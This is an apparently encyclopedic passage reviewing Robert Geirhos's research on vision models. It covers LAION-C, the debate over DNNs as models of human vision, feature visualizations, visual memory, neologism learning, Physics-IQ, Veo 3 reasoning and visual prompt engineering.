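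### LAION-C: a harder test for newer networks

By 2025 the older OOD tests had a more basic problem, because they were designed for networks trained on ImageNet, whose photographs are mostly clean. Newer networks learn from huge web-scraped collections such as LAION, which already contain blurred, noisy and badly compressed pictures. A newer network that does well on ImageNet-C may have learned to cope with unfamiliar images, or it may have seen those corruptions in training. The 2021 study could not settle this either. Geirhos and his co-authors thought CLIP was unlikely to have seen many of their stranger distortions, but likely to have seen greyscale and low-contrast images.

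*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduced six distortions that should be rare even on the web. The team rebuilt photographs as mosaics of other pictures, shifted and recoloured strips of them, or redrew them in bent vertical lines. They also covered photographs with geometric shapes or picture stickers, or brightened and darkened alternate squares. Geirhos was one of the five authors, and Wichmann lent his laboratory for the human experiment. To check that the images were unfamiliar, the team used a standard measure of distance between image collections to compare them with LAION. The distance was about 70 for LAION-C, but only about 40 for ImageNet-C.

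Nineteen people completed 11,400 trials, choosing among 16 categories. They had 2.5 seconds to look at each image, more than ten times as long as in the earlier experiments, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. Li and colleagues then compared the best person with the best of 58 networks on each distortion. The best network did much better on stickers, geometric shapes and the checkerboard. The two did about equally well on the other three distortions, and people beat every network at the strongest setting of the vertical lines. Most networks, though, did worse than people on the mosaics and the shifted strips.

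The test was hard, but the images still contained enough information to identify the objects, as extra training showed. Training on the six distortions raised one network's accuracy on stickers from 24.6% to 67.4%, although the test was then no longer OOD for that network. Li and colleagues also found that LAION-C was difficult for two general-purpose models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Both models are now well out of date, and the benchmark will become outdated too, as ImageNet-C did, if newer models train on its images.

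Networks' errors did not become more human-like as their accuracy improved. Error consistency between networks and people ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as in 2021. Li and colleagues think the best networks combine many cues, probably including the background, and so can rely on the others when a distortion destroys one.

### The dispute over models of human vision

A network that recognises objects as well as people do may still be a poor model of how people do it. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers of the University of Bristol and twelve co-authors made this point central to *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra et al., 2022), a long critique of the common claim that DNNs are the best models of human object recognition. Supporters of that claim relied mainly on how accurately DNNs classify images and how well they predict human errors and brain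 signals.

Bowers and colleagues replied that good predictions do not show that two systems work alike. In typical photograph collections, members of a category share colours and textures as well as shapes, so a network could predict people's responses from features that people hardly use. To find out which features matter, an experimenter has to vary one and hold the rest constant. They argued that DNNs account for almost none of the findings from psychological experiments that do this.

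One of their examples was the Brain-Score benchmark's use of the 2021 data. Geirhos and his co-authors had varied the images systematically, for instance to compare photographs with line drawings. Brain-Score averaged a network's results over all the conditions, which discarded the comparisons the experiments were designed to make. The 2021 team had also ranked networks by average scores, but wrote that the purpose of its benchmark was "to generate insights, not winners".

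Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, agreed with much of this. They considered only "core" object recognition, the fast naming of everyday objects, and judged DNNs "promising" but "not yet adequate" as models of it. Even the best networks of 2021 had only about half as much error consistency with people as two people had with each other. Networks also struggled with unusual viewpoints. When researchers searched for angles that would confuse them, most networks' accuracy fell from 70–80% to below 20%, although people easily recognised the published examples.

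Networks were also vulnerable to adversarial images. Changing each pixel of a photograph of bananas by at most 1% could make a ResNet-50 classify it as a crocodile. Wichmann and Geirhos conjectured that no change that small would fool a person, and invited readers to prove them wrong. They pointed out that one could assemble a set of images that people classified well and a network got entirely wrong, and another set that the network classified well and people classified badly. This would be impossible if people and networks recognised images in similar ways.

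In a separate reply to Bowers, *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023) conceded that some claims about DNNs were exaggerated and that human vision involves far more than naming objects in photographs. But they saw no evidence that DNNs were in principle unable to overcome their failures. For many of the psychological findings that DNNs fail to reproduce, no older model that takes an actual image as input succeeds either. A model that works from images makes predictions that experimenters can test and refute. Wichmann and colleagues wanted both prediction and explanation, and thought Bowers had undervalued prediction.

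Their strongest argument was that progress is fast, and that "today's limitations are often tomorrow's success stories". This is a fair warning against declaring a task impossible because one network failed at it, but it is hard to refute, since a supporter can answer any failure by pointing to the next network.

The optimists were soon proved right about robustness to distortion, as LAION-C shows for the best networks. But the critics' point about benchmarks has held up. In 2023 Imagen's scores made generative classifiers look like leading models of human object recognition, and only a controlled change to the images showed that a discriminative network could score higher. The title of *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) matches the critics' view. Li and colleagues, including Geirhos, now regard a higher score on OOD images as a sign that a network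 is becoming less like a person, because the best networks have passed human accuracy by using different strategies.

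## Explaining networks and testing video models at Google DeepMind

In Tübingen, Geirhos mostly judged networks by their answers. At Google he has also studied how to explain what happens inside them and how to control what they do. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) argues that AI now affects the world enough that it must be accurate, safe and interpretable, which requires interpretation methods that researchers can rely on.

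### What feature visualizations can show

A feature visualization is a synthetic image made to strongly activate one unit of a network. A program usually starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to raise the unit's activation. Researchers then use the image to guess what the unit responds to. Geirhos already had some reason to doubt these images. ML Anthology lists a 2021 paper he co-authored, led by Judy Borowski, which found that natural images explain a CNN's activations better than feature visualizations do.

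The 2023 study added a sanity check. If a visualization explains how a network processes photographs of cats, it should activate roughly the same units as those photographs do. The team tested this on Inception-V1, also known as GoogLeNet, because each unit in its last layer stands for a known category. In every layer, they measured how similar the activations were for a photograph and a visualization of the same category, on a scale where two photographs of the same category scored 1 and two of different categories scored 0. Through the first two thirds of the network, the visualizations scored close to 0, meaning that the activations for a cat visualization resembled those for a cat photograph about as little as the activations for a pizza photograph did. Similarity rose only in the last third.

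The mismatch would not matter much if it were limited to the earliest layers, which respond to simple features, but it continued well beyond them. The check covered one visualization method and the last layer of one network. Passing it would not prove that a method is trustworthy.

Better software could not fully solve the problem, because the maximum of a function reveals little about the rest of it. Let f(x) be a unit's activation for image x. Suppose a researcher knows which images give the highest and lowest activations, and knows those two values, f_max and f_min. Guessing the midpoint for every other image is never wrong by more than half the range. The team proved that no cleverer rule can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. For any prediction rule g based on the two images, there is a network with exactly the same visualizations for which

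max_x |f(x) − g(x)| ≥ (f_max − f_min) / 2

The researcher cannot even be sure whether a new image's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. To be sure, the researcher would need strong extra knowledge about f, for example that it is a straight-line function of a single number.

This is a worst-case result, so it does not show that visualizations are wrong about any particular trained network. The team recommends using visualizations to explore ideas but not to confirm them. Someone with access to a network can also alter it to make its feature visualizations misleading.

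### An editable visual memory

An ordinary classifier spreads what it has learned across millions of weights, which makes a single piece of knowledge hard to find, change or delete. Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues (2024), in *Towards flexible perception with visual memory*, kept the knowledge in a database instead. An existing network, such as DinoV2, turns each labelled image into a list of numbers, and the database stores the list with the label. To classify a new image, the system converts it in the same way, finds the most similar stored examples and lets them vote. An example's vote has the weight

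w = 1 / (2 + r)

where r is its rank in order of similarity. With older weighting methods, accuracy fell as more examples voted, because distant ones had too much influence.

Adding knowledge requires no training. When the team added examples of 64 new categories to a memory that held ImageNet's 1,000, the system classified about 87% of new images from the added categories correctly, and its accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed. Deleting an example from the memory removes its influence completely only if the network that converts the images did not learn from that example. The team therefore suggests training that network on public data and keeping private data in the memory.

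A user can also see which stored images led to a decision. The team used this to find images that often contributed to wrong answers, and giving them less weight raised ImageNet accuracy from 83.6% to 84.1%. A conventional classifier trained on DinoV2's output reached 86.3%. The system beat it only when a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, was given the 50 nearest examples and chose the final answer, which brought accuracy to 88.5%.

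The design resembles exemplar theory in psychology, which holds that people recognise an object by comparing it with remembered examples. Wichmann co-wrote a 2008 paper on exemplar models. The 2024 study did not test whether the system's errors resemble people's.

### New words for machine concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argued that people need new words to understand and control AI systems. Their premise is that people and machines have different concepts. For example, researchers once found a unit that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and named it the "sentiment neuron". The familiar word makes it easy to assume that the network's concept matches the human one, while a new word would remind people that it may not. People could also combine a new word with ordinary language to tell a model what they want,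 which the three authors regard as the usual purpose of communicating with machines.

One objection is that larger models will come to share human concepts without any special effort. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the gap will probably widen as machines surpass people, since people do not yet know how to do what such machines can do. Another objection is that a long enough description in existing words would suffice. They accept that such a description may be possible, but compare relying on it to having to describe a house every time instead of using the word "house".

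Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, again including Geirhos and Kim, tested the proposal in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), a paper for a 2026 conference. A language model represents each word or part of a word as a list of numbers called an embedding. The team added an invented word to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model, and trained only the new word's embedding. Each training request ended by asking for an answer of the kind the new word named, and the example answers shared a property, such as being short, flattering or wrong. Across seven properties, the new words moved Gemma's answers to 100 new questions an average of 92% of the way from its usual behaviour to that of the examples. The weakest result was 36%, for long answers.

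The team also asked Gemma what the words meant. Gemma gave "lack" as one synonym for the word that produced one-sentence answers. Asking it for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, even though the synonym had seemed wrong. The same request shortened the replies of another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

"Lack" is the kind of machine concept that the proposal predicts. The main results are weaker support, because most of the seven properties already have simple English names, and the team even produced the example answers by prompting a stronger model in English. A harder case was a property with no such name: a stronger Gemini model would assign the answer a higher probability. New words gave some control over this property, while examples in the prompt generally did not.

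### A physics test for video models

Video models learn largely by predicting how videos continue. To do this well, a model might have to learn that objects fall and that liquids mix, or it might only learn what such events usually look like. Motamed and colleagues built the Physics-IQ benchmark to test which of these happens. It uses real events that are unlikely to appear in training videos, such as a rubber duck interrupting a row of falling dominoes.

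They filmed 66 scenarios from three angles, twice each, which gave 396 eight-second videos. A model receives the first three seconds, or only the last frame of them, usually with a description of the scene. It then generates the next five seconds. A program marks the areas where something moves in the real video (A) and the generated one (B), and measures their overlap:

overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

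One version of this measure checks only where movement happens, another also checks when, and a third checks how much movement there is. A fourth measure compares the pixels directly. The combined score is scaled so that two real takes of the same event score 100.

To measure realism, the team borrowed the two-alternative forced-choice test from psychophysics. The observer sees a real video and a generated one in random order and has to pick out the generated one. Here the observer was a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, instead of a person. Four of the eight results were as follows:

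| Model | Physics-IQ score | Generated videos identified (chance: 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| VideoPoet, given several frames | 29.5 | 77.3% |
| Lumiere, given several frames | 23.0 | 86.9% |
| Runway Gen 3 | 22.8 | 74.8% |
| Sora | 10.0 | 55.6% |

Sora made the videos that were hardest to tell from real ones, but it had the lowest physics score. The team found no significant correlation between realism and physics score across the eight models. Eight models are too few to show that the two are unrelated, and Sora lost points partly for cutting to another view when told to keep the camera still. Individual videos are clearer evidence that realistic footage can be physically impossible. Each frame of one Runway Gen 3 video looks realistic, but when a burning match is lowered into a glass of water, a candle appears from nowhere and catches fire.

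Rädsch, Asano and colleagues later audited the benchmark in *Physics-IQ Verified* (2026), with Geirhos and Jaini as advisers. Of the 198 videos used for testing, 69 had unclear descriptions and 59 contained movement unrelated to the physics. Rewriting the descriptions roughly doubled Sora 2's score, from 12.7 to 25.3, largely by reducing unwanted camera movement. The full set of corrections also changed the ranking of the six models tested. Even a fixed test can give unstable results for a model that its owner can change. With the original descriptions, Sora 2 scored 42.8 in October 2025 but 12.7 in April 2026. By then, the best published score on the original benchmark had reached 62.6, more than twice VideoPoet's.

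### Veo 3 and "chain-of-frames" reasoning

Language models once needed separate training for translation, summarising and other tasks, but now a written instruction is usually enough. Geirhos had the idea of testing whether the same was becoming true of video models. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Veo 3 a starting image and an instruction, and checked whether the resulting video solved the task. They analysed 18,384 videos.

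The team generated 12 videos for each of 62 qualitative tasks and judged the results themselves. The tasks ranged from finding edges to simulating floating objects, rolling a burrito and solving simple puzzles. In one, Veo 3 had to bring out the shape of a cat in a cue-conflict image like those in the 2018 texture study. On another seven tasks, the team scored Veo 3 quantitatively and compared it with the older Veo 2.

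The team named the most ambitious ability "chain-of-frames" reasoning, after the "chain of thought" that language models write out while working on a problem. A video model can work through a visual problem in steps by changing the scene a little in each frame. In a maze, for example, it has to move a red circle along the path to a green one without crossing a wall. Veo 3 solved 78% of 5 × 5 mazes at least once in ten tries, compared with 14% for Veo 2.

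Success within ten tries is useful only if someone can recognise the correct video, which is easy for a maze but not for every problem. Google's image editor Nano Banana matched or beat Veo 3 on rectangular mazes, although it solved none of the irregular ones. Veo 3 did worse than chance on visual analogies that involved reflecting or rotating an object.

The team acknowledged that specialised models were still better at many tasks. On edge detection, Veo 3 scored 0.77 at best, against 0.90 for the best specialised model. A language model also rewrote the instructions before Veo received them, and it probably solved some tasks itself, such as the Sudoku puzzles. For the mazes and two other key tasks, the team checked that a language model alone could not reliably solve them from the image.

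Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) were less optimistic in *Are video models ready as zero-shot reasoners?*, which introduced the MME-CoF benchmark. They tested Veo 3 on 12 kinds of reasoning and found it promising on short spatial problems and local movement, but weak on long chains of cause and effect, strict geometric rules and abstract logic. They concluded that video models were not yet reliable reasoners on their own. The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because Wiedemer and colleagues took any success in 12 attempts as a sign of ability, while Guo and colleagues asked whether the models were reliable.

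### Redrawing the task

A model may also fail a test more because of how the problem is presented than because it lacks the ability. Wiedemer and colleagues had suggested this for Veo 3, since the same maze can be shown as a black-and-white grid or as a photograph of an apartment from above. Geirhos, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Visual prompt engineering for video models*. They do not discuss MME-CoF's results, but their experiments partly answer them.

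Their method changes how the starting image looks while keeping the problem the same. An "ideator", which can be a person or a language model, writes an instruction for the change. An "editor", usually an image-editing model, follows it and produces several versions. An optional "filter" then chooses the version v that scores best for quality and faithfulness to the original image x:

v* = arg max_v S(v, x)

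The main experiment used 100 sketches of a white ball above a set of sloping black lines. The task was to predict which of three buckets the ball would fall into. The researchers came up with the restyling themselves, asking for a realistic photograph with a red billiard ball and wooden shelves in the same positions. Nano Banana Pro made five versions of each sketch, Gemini 3.1 Pro selected one, and the researchers checked that the problem had not become easier. Veo 3.1 then generated videos from both the original sketches and the selected versions.

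| Starting image | Veo 3.1, one video | Veo 3.1, majority vote over 20 videos |
|---|---|---|
| Sketch | 41.3% | 50.0% |
| Photograph-like version | 59.3% | 68.0% |

Guessing would be right a third of the time. One attempt with a realistic image did better than a vote over 20 attempts with the sketch, and took far less computation.

Unlike the sketches, the realistic versions had natural materials and visible depth. To separate the effects of these two properties, the team made a third set that had depth but unnatural textures. Most models did no better on this set than on the sketches, so depth alone could not explain the improvement. Geirhos had isolated single properties in the same way in his early image-degradation experiments.

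Comparing the realistic images with the control images, which had unnatural textures, is more informative than comparing them with the sketches. The realistic images had a different text prompt from the sketches, and a different program scored the videos, so these differences could explain part of the gain from 41.3% to 59.3%. The control images had the same text prompt as the realistic ones, so wording cannot explain the difference in results between those two sets.

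A further experiment suggests that realism helps by keeping objects stable, since a problem is hard to solve when its parts keep changing. The team asked Veo 3.1 to move red and blue objects along two paths until they met, and redrew the scene in steps from plain circles on dashed lines to wagons on railway tracks. People judged whether anything in the video had appeared, vanished or changed shape without reason. None of the 100 videos of the plainest scene were judged free of such changes, compared with 59% for the most realistic one. Geirhos and colleagues suspect that video models learn mainly from realistic footage, and suggest that this "realism bias" may itself be an unwanted shortcut.

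They also had Gemini 3.1 Pro propose 20 new appearances for each of several tasks. The best one for sorting three numbers raised Veo 3.1's success rate from 4% to 76%. Such gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the team picked the best of 20 after scoring them all, and this task had only five starting images. Rewriting the text instead of the image raised the success rate on this task to 86%.

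Longer problems remained difficult. Veo 3.1 could not solve the two hardest levels of a puzzle about freeing a car from a crowded car park, so the team left them out. It failed largely because it could not keep complex scenes consistent. This agrees with MME-CoF's finding about long sequences. Connecting dots of the same colour also remained hard, whichever image or text the team tried.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, which can read images but answers in text, scored 96% on the original ball-and-ramp sketches, far above any of the video models. Geirhos and colleagues then turned the buckets upside down and told the model it could answer that the ball would not fall into any of them. Its accuracy dropped to 4%. When asked directly, it recognized in every case that the buckets were upside down, but it still usually chose the bucket that would have been correct had they been upright.
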